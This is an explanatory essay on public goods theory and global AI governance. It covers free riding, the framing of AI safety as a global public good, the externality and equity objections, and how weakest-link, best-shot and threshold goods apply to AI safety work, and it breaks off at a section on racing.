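# Public goods in global AI governance: can state-sponsored forums reduce AI risks?

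## What is a public good, and why do states supply too few global ones?

In economics, a public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Street lighting and national defence are examples. When the benefits reach people in most or all countries, the good is a global public good, and a stable climate is the standard example. Governments host summits, open dialogues and found organisations to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and they often present this work as a contribution to a global public good. Whether the label fits depends on what the term covers and on why such goods tend to be undersupplied.

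The word "public" is a little misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that the economic definition has little to do with who produces the good. For example, many governments sell electricity, which economists consider a private good, and a few neighbours can produce a public good by cleaning up a park.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it reduces what others can use. Rice is rivalrous, but a symphony is not, because any number of people can enjoy it. A good is excludable if someone can stop others from using it. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it. A streetlight is not, because a householder who pays for one can't stop the neighbours from walking home by its light. A good can have both properties, either one, or neither.

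| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good. Everyday: food. International: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good. Everyday: a film in a cinema. International: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource. Everyday: groundwater under a village. International: ocean fish stocks | Public good. Everyday: street lighting. International: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

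The international examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues. Their oil reserve example is debatable. If two countries can each drill into the same field from their own side of the border, neither can exclude the other, which makes the oil more like the fish example.

Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* that the definition took longer to develop, and owed more to Richard Musgrave, than economists suggest when they credit it to Paul Samuelson, as they usually do. Samuelson's 1954 paper defined what he called a "collective consumption good" by non-rivalry alone. Musgrave was the first to combine non-rivalry with non-excludability, in 1969, and the four-way table dates from a 1973 book he wrote with Peggy Musgrave. Non-rivalry makes it wasteful to turn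 anyone away, since one more user costs nothing, while non-excludability makes it hard to get anyone to pay.

Few real goods fit in one cell. The economist Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that most of what governments provide, such as highways, hospitals and libraries, gets worse for each user as more people use it. Samuelson agreed. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, he replied that his public good was a "polar case" and that most government activity blends the two extremes. Goods also move between cells. Radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who hadn't paid. Law matters as much as technology. A car is a private good partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. So whether a good is public is sometimes a decision. For example, a state that runs a satellite network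 can use the same satellites to send an encrypted signal or an open one.

Non-excludability also means nobody can opt out. All citizens get the same amount of national defence, whether they would prefer more or less.

Public goods are closely related to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision that caused them. Every public good creates a beneficial externality, because people who didn't pay for it gain from it. But not every beneficial externality comes from a public good. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, which is an externality, but pollination may be rivalrous, and the beekeeper may be able to withhold it.

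### How much of a public good is enough

Each buyer of a private good keeps buying until one more unit is worth no more to that buyer than it costs. A unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's 1954 condition is therefore that a public good should be supplied up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost.

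$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MB_i = MC$$

Here *n* is the number of people or countries that benefit, *MB*<sub>i</sub> is what one more unit is worth to party *i*, and *MC* is what that unit costs to produce. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, derives the condition for two people who share a flat. They should enlarge the flat until the amounts each would pay for one more unit of space add up to the cost of that unit. If either decided alone and considered only their own comfort, the flat would be too small.

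The condition defines the right amount of the good but gives no way to reach it. A planner would need to know what the good is worth to each party, and each party has a reason to understate that value in the hope that others will pay. Samuelson recognized this problem, and Hammond reports that he toyed with the idea of indoctrinating citizens to report their valuations honestly but did not think they would comply. Later economists designed schemes that reward honest reporting. The best known is the Groves-Clarke mechanism, in which each participant receives or pays a sum that depends on what the others bid. The mechanism works in theory, but keeping everyone truthful can require very large payments that somebody has to fund.

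### Four states and a free rider

Free riding means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. Suppose that four states each have 10 units of money, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each of the four states, so it costs its contributor 1 and produces 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in total. By Samuelson's condition, the states should contribute everything they have, because the total benefit of each unit exceeds its cost no matter how much they have already contributed.

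If all four contribute, the project holds 40 units and each state ends with 16. If none contributes, each keeps its 10. But a state that contributes nothing while the other three contribute keeps its 10 and collects 0.4 × 30 = 12, so it ends with 22. The three contributors each end with 12.

| Number of other states that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
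| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, keeping the money leaves a state with 6 more, so it does better by holding back whatever it expects the others to do, even if it trusts them. All four states reason this way and end with 10 each, when they could have had 16 each. This is a cooperation problem, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all lose if all defect. The two-player version is called the prisoner's dilemma.

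The example is more extreme than most real cases because each unit is worth the same as the last. When the first units are worth more than later ones, self-interested parties supply some of the good, but too little. In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), two people buy fireworks that both can watch. Each buys 20, and the total of 40 is less than the best amount because neither buyer considers the other's enjoyment.

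Musgrave set out the free-rider argument in a footnote in 1939. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, earlier writers had treated people who use public services without wanting to pay as a "pathological group". Musgrave asked what would happen if everyone behaved like that. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and a year later Mancur Olson extended the argument to all kinds of collective action.

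In experiments, people contribute more to public goods than pure self-interest would predict. Typically, each student in a group receives some money and decides privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Purely self-interested players would give nothing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contributions typically come to between 40% and 60% of the best possible total. They then decline over repeated rounds, though never to zero. One well-supported explanation is that many players are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do and stop when they notice free riders. These results count against the prediction that nobody will contribute, but contributions still fall short of the best possible total. Students deciding what to do with ten euros are also only a rough guide to how finance ministries behave.

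### Why it is harder between states

Within a country, governments usually solve this problem by taxing everyone to pay for the public good. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses out of personal interest unless a compulsory levy repaid them, because no one could make passing ships pay for the light. Britain tied the light to a private good, the use of a port, by charging ships "light dues" when they called at one, where the authorities could collect.

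No government can tax states. An international body can ask its members for contributions, but a country that dislikes the bill can refuse to join, leave or not pay, and treaties have to supply their own means of enforcement. Musgrave, who was not writing about diplomacy, argued in 1941 that because of free riding, no one should expect a unanimous vote to pay for a collective good, and that requiring unanimity would lead to total inaction. Among citizens, this is an argument for majority voting and taxes. States have neither remedy, since each must agree to an obligation before it is bound.

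Neighbours can keep a street clean through habit, disapproval and concern for one another, and they meet often enough for a bad reputation to hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most such informal mechanisms are likely to work better for local public goods than for national or global ones. States also meet repeatedly, which helps, but there are nearly two hundred of them, and their circumstances differ widely. Small groups have an easier time, according to lecture notes from UC San Diego, because organising them takes fewer resources, each member's contribution makes a visible difference, and each member gets a larger share of the benefit.

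### Olson's exception: the privileged group

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) allowed for one case in which a self-interested group gets its public good. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to make it worth paying the whole cost alone.

Suppose one of the four states is large and gains 1.2 from every unit contributed, while the other three still gain 0.4. The large state does better by contributing, regardless of what the others do, because it gets back 1.2 for each unit it puts in. It contributes all 10 of its units and ends with 12. The others contribute nothing, keep their 10 and receive 4 more, so they end with 14 each. The only contributor ends with less than the others, an outcome Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small.

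Even then the group gets too little. If all four contributed, the large state would have 48 and the others 16 each, so all of them would be better off. The large state could also pay a small one to contribute and still profit, because each unit the small state contributes costs it a net 0.6 and brings the large state 1.2. Such a deal requires the two to negotiate and to trust each other to keep to it.

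Something similar happens when a big trading nation patrols a shipping lane against pirates to protect its own cargo and makes everyone else's ships safer too. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might treat AI safety the same way, by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves, but add that powers acting alone could also spur one another into a race. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture, as well as size and wealth, determine which groups are privileged. That seems right for states. A government may gain a great deal from a global public good and still not pay for it because voters want the money spent at home.

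### Global public goods

The concept of global public goods became more widely used after 1999, when the United Nations Development Programme sponsored *Global Public Goods*, a collection edited by Kaul, Grunberg and Stern. The editors observed that much of the work governments labelled as foreign aid had little to do with poverty and instead addressed the ozone hole, climate change, HIV, drug trafficking and unstable financial markets. They called this work "global housekeeping" and thought it needed its own rationale, separate from charity.

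A stable climate fits the definition well. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on global temperature wherever it is released, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, by contrast, is a common-pool resource, because each country's emissions use up some of what is left. The eradication of smallpox is another global public good. The disease stopped spreading in the late 1970s, and a child born today in any country benefits from its absence, whether or not that country helped pay for the campaign. The campaign would have failed if the virus had kept spreading in even one place.

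Neither good benefits everyone equally. A country that depends on oil exports may lose from a successful climate policy, at least for some decades. The four-state example doesn't fit that country, because it isn't free riding on something it wants. Disputes over global public goods are often as much about fairness as about free riding.

The term's meaning has also broadened. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, a later chapter from the same line of work, presents a wider definition proposed by Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza, and replaces the economist's "optimal supply" with a standard of "adequate provision". The wider usage suits diplomats, who need a phrase for things that countries ought to share. But the prediction that states will supply too little depends on the narrow definition. If a government can exclude others from a good, it can charge them for access, which largely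 removes the reason to expect a shortage.

### State-sponsored forums

No authority can make states contribute to a global public good, so governments that want one have to talk to one another, often in state-sponsored forums. A state-sponsored forum is a recurring meeting or organisation that one or more governments convene, host or pay for. Many aim to produce a shared framework, meaning a common text of principles, standards, commitments or procedures. Since 2023, different countries have hosted a series of international summits on AI. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China promoted, began in Shanghai in July 2026. The leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, also hold their own talks.

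## Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

A low risk of AI catastrophe is a global public good. If developers keep control of their systems and nobody uses one to cause a pandemic, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments did nothing to help. One country's benefit from the lower risk does not reduce any other's, and no government could exclude another country from it.

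But nobody can buy or build that low risk directly. It depends on research, tests, rules, computers and skilled people, which are different kinds of goods. Similarly, the eradication of smallpox was a public good, but each dose of vaccine was a private one because it could protect only one person. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a safety framework may benefit the whole world while the tools that make it work remain excludable or rivalrous.

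"AI safety" also covers more than catastrophes. Blomquist and colleagues include biased outputs and privacy violations. A hospital that corrects a biased diagnostic system mainly protects its own patients, which is valuable but isn't a global public good. The term "global public good" best fits safety work that prevents harm that would cross borders.

### Applying the two tests to the inputs

| Input | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
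|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety method | No | No | Public good |
| Open-source evaluation tool | No | No | Public good |
| Incident report | No | Only while confidential | Public good if published, otherwise club good |
| Secret test result | No | Yes | Club good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Open model weights | No | No, once released | Public good, but can raise the risk |

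Once a company publishes a technique for making models refuse dangerous requests, any developer can use it, and the company can't easily charge them. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private firms invest less in ideas than society would want, because others can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to exploratory safety research, which benefits many people besides whoever pays its high upfront costs. The market therefore probably supplies too little of this research.

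Open-source evaluation tools pass both tests too. The British government's AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI systems, released Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that an international network of such institutes used both tools in a joint testing exercise, though neither tool came out of international cooperation. One country paid for each tool and the others could use it for free, but someone has to keep paying for maintenance.

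An incident report describes a case in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. The information is non-rivalrous, so whether it is a public good or a club good depends on who can see it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours, while California's S.B. 53 and the European Union's code of practice set deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident. But companies that must tell a regulator don't necessarily have to tell competitors or other countries. The existing public databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they miss incidents that journalists don't find. A regulator can turn the club good into a public good by publishing the lessons from confidential reports, but companies may then be less candid in later reports.

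Some safety information should probably remain a club good, shared only within a limited group. Suppose a safety institute finds that a model can help plan a biological attack, and tells only the developer and two allied governments. Each can use the information without leaving less for the others, but everyone else is excluded. Publishing the full result could protect the model's users, but it could also show an attacker what to ask.

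Computing power and expert staff are private goods. A chip that is running a safety test can't train another model at the same time, and its owner decides who may use it. A specialist who takes a job at an AI company is no longer available to a regulator. Both are scarce and very unevenly distributed. *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024) reports that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. A published safety method is free to everyone, but a country without chips or specialists may not be able to do much with it.

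Open model weights are the hardest case. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or modify the model. One person's copy doesn't reduce anyone else's access, and a developer can't recall weights after releasing them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the irreversibility dilemma. It reports that before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

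These weights meet the economic definition of a public good, which doesn't require a good to be harmless. Because they are non-excludable, a terrorist can use them as freely as a hospital can. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that malicious actors can easily get around the safeguards on open models, and that companies have little incentive to develop better ones. An input can therefore be non-rival and non-excludable and still reduce the supply of the final good.

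### Three layers

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from British, American and Chinese institutions, sort AI-related public goods into three layers.

- The technical layer contains safe and reliable systems, and the evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols that help to produce them.
- The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. This knowledge becomes more valuable as more people contribute to it, but the expertise needed to develop and apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.
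- The institutional layer contains governance frameworks, best practices and plans for responding to incidents. One country can adapt another's plan without making it less useful, though the people who know how to carry it out may be in short supply.

The layers are a useful inventory, but each one mixes public goods with other goods. The technical layer, for example, includes both open-source test software and a company's proprietary version of the same software. The authors acknowledge this and add that countries may keep safety tools to themselves to preserve a technological lead, even when sharing them would make everyone safer.

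### Safety work that also advances capabilities

One reason to withhold a safety tool is that it may also make AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could help people supervise AI systems but also build more sophisticated and riskier ones. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. This method makes models both safer and more useful, so a government that shared a better version of it with a rival would also help the rival build more useful models.

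In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They extracted a single measure of general capability from dozens of chat models' scores on standard tests, and it accounted for around 70% of the differences in performance. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with this measure, so a developer could improve its safety scores just by making a more capable model. The title refers to presenting such gains as progress on safety. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, not that the benchmark is good.

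The overlap doesn't make a safety method rivalrous, because one country's use of it doesn't leave less for another. But a country that shares a method loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. Governments that care about their lead over a rival may therefore restrict access to it, making a potential public good a club good.

Blomquist and colleagues think that incident response plans, tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and documentation standards can be separated fairly well from capability research. Research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is harder to separate. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of possible cooperation between rivals, and judged verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system,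 such as how much computing power a company used to train it. This doesn't usually make the system more capable, though an inspector in a data centre might learn about the data centre's security.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were also safer if nobody could set off a Soviet warhead without permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the commercial example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards.

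### What the 2024 statements call the public good

Three documents from September 2024 use the phrase "global public good", each for a different thing.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that governments should recognize AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global. It proposes agreements on emergency preparedness, a requirement that developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable models before deploying them, and international funds for independent research on safety and verification. It also asks states to cooperate on safety and keep it separate from their competition over capabilities. This is difficult because safety and capabilities overlap.

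Two weeks later, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after a meeting at the United Nations. Its third point, "Fostering AI as a global public good", treats AI itself as the public good and concerns beneficial AI systems and their role in improving health and education. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped convene the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the declaration, so he does not seem to consider the two ideas incompatible.

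The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, used the phrase more narrowly. In its final report, the group argued for an international scientific panel partly on the grounds that pooling scientific knowledge globally would enable "joint investment in a global public good".

| Document | The public good in its text | Blomquist and colleagues' reading |
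|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | AI safety | Safety measures and verification protocols |
| Manhattan Declaration | AI | Scientific knowledge and cooperation |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Pooled scientific knowledge | Knowledge, standards and capacity |

Blomquist and colleagues' comparison is helpful on the general aims of each document but doesn't always match its wording. The Venice scientists reasoned from the global nature of the risk, which is an argument about the final good rather than protocols. The Manhattan Declaration calls for scientific cooperation, but under a different heading. The comparison also covers *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024. Blomquist and colleagues read it as treating knowledge sharing and the capacity to govern AI as the public goods.

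### "AI safety is a public good" and "AI is a public good"

People often confuse the claim that AI safety is a public good, which is about protection from harm, with the claim that AI itself is a public good, which is about access to a technology. For example, Gardels titled his Noema magazine article about the Venice meeting *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, but described the outcome as a consensus on "regulating AI as a global public good".

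The second claim, that AI itself is a public good, is mostly false as a description. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse any customer, and a government can restrict exports of the chips that run it. Open-weight models come closer to being public goods, but running them still takes hardware. People who call AI a public good usually mean that it ought to be available to everyone, a broader sense of the term that became common among diplomats. That demand is widespread. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use the most capable models and on what terms.

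Wider access to AI conflicts with safety when it makes misuse easier. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, releasing its weights would give everyone access but make everyone less safe. Keeping the weights closed would limit access and reduce that risk, but it would also leave decisions about a powerful technology to a few companies and governments.

But they don't always conflict. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny and safety research among the benefits of open weights. *Position* (2025) proposes a compromise in which companies would have to release small models derived from their largest ones. Independent researchers could then develop safety techniques on the small models, and the companies could apply them to the large ones.

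Openness could also weaken the incentive to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models several companies competing to develop advanced AI first. In the model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan cautions that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

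### The externality objection

A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They decide how fast to develop it and how carefully to test it, but much of the risk is an externality that falls on everyone else. When a factory poisons a river, the people downstream usually want the factory to stop or pay, rather than to fund clean water themselves. On this view, calling AI safety a shared good spreads the developers' responsibility to everyone else.

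The economics behind the objection is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies may invest too little in reducing harms that fall on third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about catastrophes, arguing that companies keep the gains from frontier development but don't consider the possible harm when deciding what to build and release. Blomquist and colleagues accept that the public-good framing could make leading developers and states less accountable. They also worry that it could discourage companies from investing in safety if others expected them to give the results away.

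In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them have at stake, but each considers only its own loss. With three companies, each counts a third of the danger its speed adds. The model leaves out losses to everyone else, so the real externality would be larger. In the main scenario, the companies race through the critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario.

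The externality is only part of the problem in Gan's model, because competition for the commercial prize would give each company a reason to hurry even if it bore the full danger it created for the others. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to this competition, and about 44% in a version that starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe.

The externality and public-good analyses complement each other. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good, like clean air, and developers can raise that risk just as factories can pollute the air. Under the externality analysis, developers cause the harm and should bear its cost. The public-good analysis explains why the people at risk may fail to make them do so, since each can free ride on the others' efforts.

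Between countries, the two problems are closely linked. The government best placed to regulate a developer is usually the one where the developer is based. If it imposes strict rules, its own industry bears most of the cost while people everywhere share the benefit. Regulating a developer therefore contributes to a global public good, and governments have the usual reasons to contribute too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think others won't do the same.

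Several proposals use both analyses. The Venice scientists called safety a public good but also wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe and submit to independent audits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends liability for companies that deploy unchecked systems and public investment in ways to check them. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make companies partly liable for one another's catastrophic failures. Each company would then benefit from sharing its safety tools with competitors, so the liability rule would help supply a public good.

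Making AI companies liable for harm may not increase their spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Liability gives the supplier a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also lowers profits throughout the supply chain, which leaves less to spend. Either effect can be larger, and the supplier may pass the cost on by charging higher fees. A company also can't compensate the victims of a disaster that bankrupts it, so liability works least well for the largest risks.

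The objection is right about who should pay for much of AI safety. But the final good may still be public, and developers might still supply too little basic research and too few testing tools even if they paid for the harm they caused. The objection is a good reason to distrust any statement that safety is "everyone's responsibility" if it doesn't specify what developers and their governments have to do.

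### The equity objection

Many developing countries object to the priorities behind the phrase. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked for finance, mandatory technology transfer and open-source AI. A government with few computers and an unreliable electricity supply may see frontier safety rules as a burden imposed by countries that already have the technology. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to the fear in climate negotiations that limits on emissions would prevent poorer countries from industrialising.

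Poorer countries have also had little say in the rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Critics of climate governance argue that language about shared goods can hide such inequalities, because it implies that everyone should help with a problem that a few countries created.

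These countries do care about safety. The South Centre wants developing countries to help set safety standards and to have the means to test AI systems themselves. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that two networks of civil society groups asked for a worldwide moratorium on systems that threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons. They object less to having safety rules than to who writes them, who pays and which harms take priority.

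The same groups want AI cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which comes from the United Nations climate convention. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that this principle holds every state accountable for addressing climate change while allowing for differences in what they can do. For AI, every state might agree to report serious incidents and not to shelter developers from stricter rules elsewhere. States with frontier developers would take on the more expensive duties, such as testing the most capable models and helping other countries build their own expertise. The World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments could raise money by auctioning permits to developers and spend some of it on auditing and evaluation in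 countries that lack them.

This answers much of the equity objection and some of the externality objection, because those who create the most risk would bear the most burden. It would be harder to apply to AI than to the climate, because countries can measure their emissions in tonnes but have no comparable unit for their contribution to AI risk. The climate convention's list of countries wouldn't work either, since it places China, one of the two leading AI powers, among the developing countries. An AI agreement could instead assign duties according to where companies train and run frontier models, and revise them when those locations change.

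## How do separate safety efforts add up to lower risk for everyone?

Companies and governments each decide how much to do about AI risk, and everyone lives with the combined result. If one developer tests its systems thoroughly and another doesn't test at all, the world might be about half as safe as it could be, or hardly safer than if neither had tested. This difference affects whose efforts are worth funding and what governments should ask of one another when they meet.

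### Sums, minimums and maximums

In the example of the four states and their common project, contributions added up, and economists long assumed that public goods worked this way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution. In the standard example, each landowner on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, and the island is only as protected from flooding as its lowest stretch of wall. The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, as when several countries try to deflect an asteroid and only one needs to succeed.

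Economists also recognise threshold goods, which provide nothing until the total reaches some minimum. Half a bridge doesn't get anyone across half a river.

Suppose state A puts in 9 units of effort, state B puts in 6 and state C puts in 1. In the table, *x*<sub>i</sub> is state *i*'s effort and *T* is the threshold, here 17.

| Type of good | Amount everyone gets | Result for 9, 6 and 1 | Whose extra unit changes it |
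|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | $\sum x_i$ | 16 | Anyone's |
| Weakest-link | $\min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ | 1 | Only C's |
| Best-shot | $\max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ | 9 | Only A's |
| Threshold | Nothing if $\sum x_i < T$, otherwise the whole good | Nothing | Anyone's, because 17 completes the total |

With a weakest-link good, eight of A's nine units and five of B's six are wasted because C contributes only one. C can improve the result by itself until it reaches 6, after which B has to do more as well. With a best-shot good, B and C could stop work without changing the result, and B would need four more units to improve it. With the threshold good, the three states' 16 units achieve nothing because the threshold is 17. One more unit from any state would be enough, whereas a threshold of 20 would require four more.

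The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett brought these distinctions into the study of international cooperation. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett argues that asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, disease eradication on the weakest links, and limiting climate change on aggregate effort. He puts mutual restraint, where states have to refrain from doing something, in a separate category.

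### Who has a reason to hold back

With a summation good, states are always tempted to free ride, as the four states found. The temptation is much weaker with a weakest-link good. If A and B are both at 9 and C stays at 1, C loses most of the good too, so it can't rely on the others' efforts for a high level of protection. But if A expects the others to stay at 1, it has no reason to go higher either. This is a coordination problem, in which each state wants to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, and they can all get stuck at a low level that none of them likes.

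Best-shot goods have the opposite difficulty. Once one state has done the work, the others gain nothing by repeating it, so each may wait for another to go first. Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989). Their laboratory experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed this.

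All of this assumes that the parties want the good about equally and can afford it. C may be at 1 because it is poor, in which case A would do better to pay for C's wall than to raise its own. Or C may profit from low effort, for example because foreign companies move there to avoid stricter rules. C then gains by holding back, whatever the others do. This turns the coordination problem into a cooperation problem, even though the smallest contribution still sets the level.

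A forum would have to do something different for each type of good. For a summation good, it needs a rule for how much each member contributes and a way to check who has contributed. For a weakest-link good, its members should spend their time and money on the lowest performer, since a new pledge by the best one wouldn't make anyone safer. For a best-shot good, someone has to fund one strong project, or a few, and get the result to everybody who could use it, but not every country has to sign on. For a threshold good, the members have to agree on a target and on shares that add up to it, because each will want some assurance that its own share won't be wasted.

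### Sorting AI safety work

Blomquist and colleagues place AI safety work in three of these groups. They suggest treating fundamental advances, such as methods for formally verifying what a system will do, as best-shot goods. They class the joint development of safety assessment standards as an aggregate-effort good, and basic safety and monitoring capacity in every country where companies develop or deploy AI as a weakest-link good. This is a sensible start, but many safety measures have parts that belong in different groups.

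A new alignment method is mainly a best-shot good. A single published method that works on very capable systems is enough for every developer, while ten that each fail on those systems don't add up to one that works. But researchers build on one another's partial results, so the efforts that lead to a discovery are closer to additive. Nobody knows in advance which attempt will be the best, so a prudent funder would also back several.

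Racing can also lead to fewer safety discoveries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares the level of capability that developers can handle safely with the level they have reached. It points out that a race leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level and draws people and computing power away from safety research.

Evaluation software is better described as a summation good, because each institute's tests can cover something the others miss. One institute can write tests for whether a model helps with cyberattacks, another for whether it helps with biological weapons, and a third for whether it refuses dangerous requests in Hindi or Swahili. The program that runs the tests is an exception, because a second good program would mostly duplicate the first.

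The weakest-link rule fits the security of model weights well, because a thief needs only one copy. If a developer, its cloud provider and a government customer all hold the same weights, the weights are only as secure as the worst-protected copy. But the rule applies only to models of similar power. A careless company whose model is years behind the frontier isn't the weak link, because stealing that model would give the thief little that isn't already available.

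Restraint by the least careful frontier developer looks like the clearest weakest-link case, but strictly speaking the risks accumulate. Suppose that two careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 5% chance, all independent of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (0.999 \times 0.999 \times 0.95) \approx 5.2\%$$

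The total risk falls to about 5.1% if one of the careful developers halves its risk, but to about 2.7% if the careless one does. The total therefore depends mostly on the least careful developer, and weakest-link is a good approximation as long as developers differ a lot in how careful they are. If they were all about equally careless, everyone's improvement would count, and restraint would behave more like a summation good.

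A verified limit on the size of training runs would start to protect people only when the AI chips outside the inspection system were too few to train a forbidden model. If inspectors could account for half of the world's AI chips, a government or company could still train such a model on the other half.

### When a good changes type

A vaccine is a best-shot good while researchers are looking for it. Once they have it, eradicating the disease is a weakest-link good, as it was with smallpox. An alignment method could go the same way. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the extent to which developer *i* adopts the best available method, from 0 to 1, the protection everyone gets is roughly

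$$\max(x_1, \dots, x_n) \times \min(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

A mediocre safety method that every frontier developer uses may therefore protect people more than an excellent one that a single developer ignores. Getting developers to adopt a method is likely to be harder than inventing it if the method slows training or makes the model less useful. A forum that only funded the research and published the results would not have addressed adoption.

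The change can also go the other way. Suppose a company uses its best model to find security holes in common software and gets them fixed before anyone can use other models to exploit them. That one company's effort then protects people from this kind of attack, even if the attacker uses the least careful developer's model. Few defences work this way, and a fix protects only the computers whose owners install it.

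### Racing to the precipice

So far the efforts have stayed fixed at 9, 6 and 1. In a race, how careful each developer is depends on what it expects from its rivals, and several economists and philosophers have modeled this.

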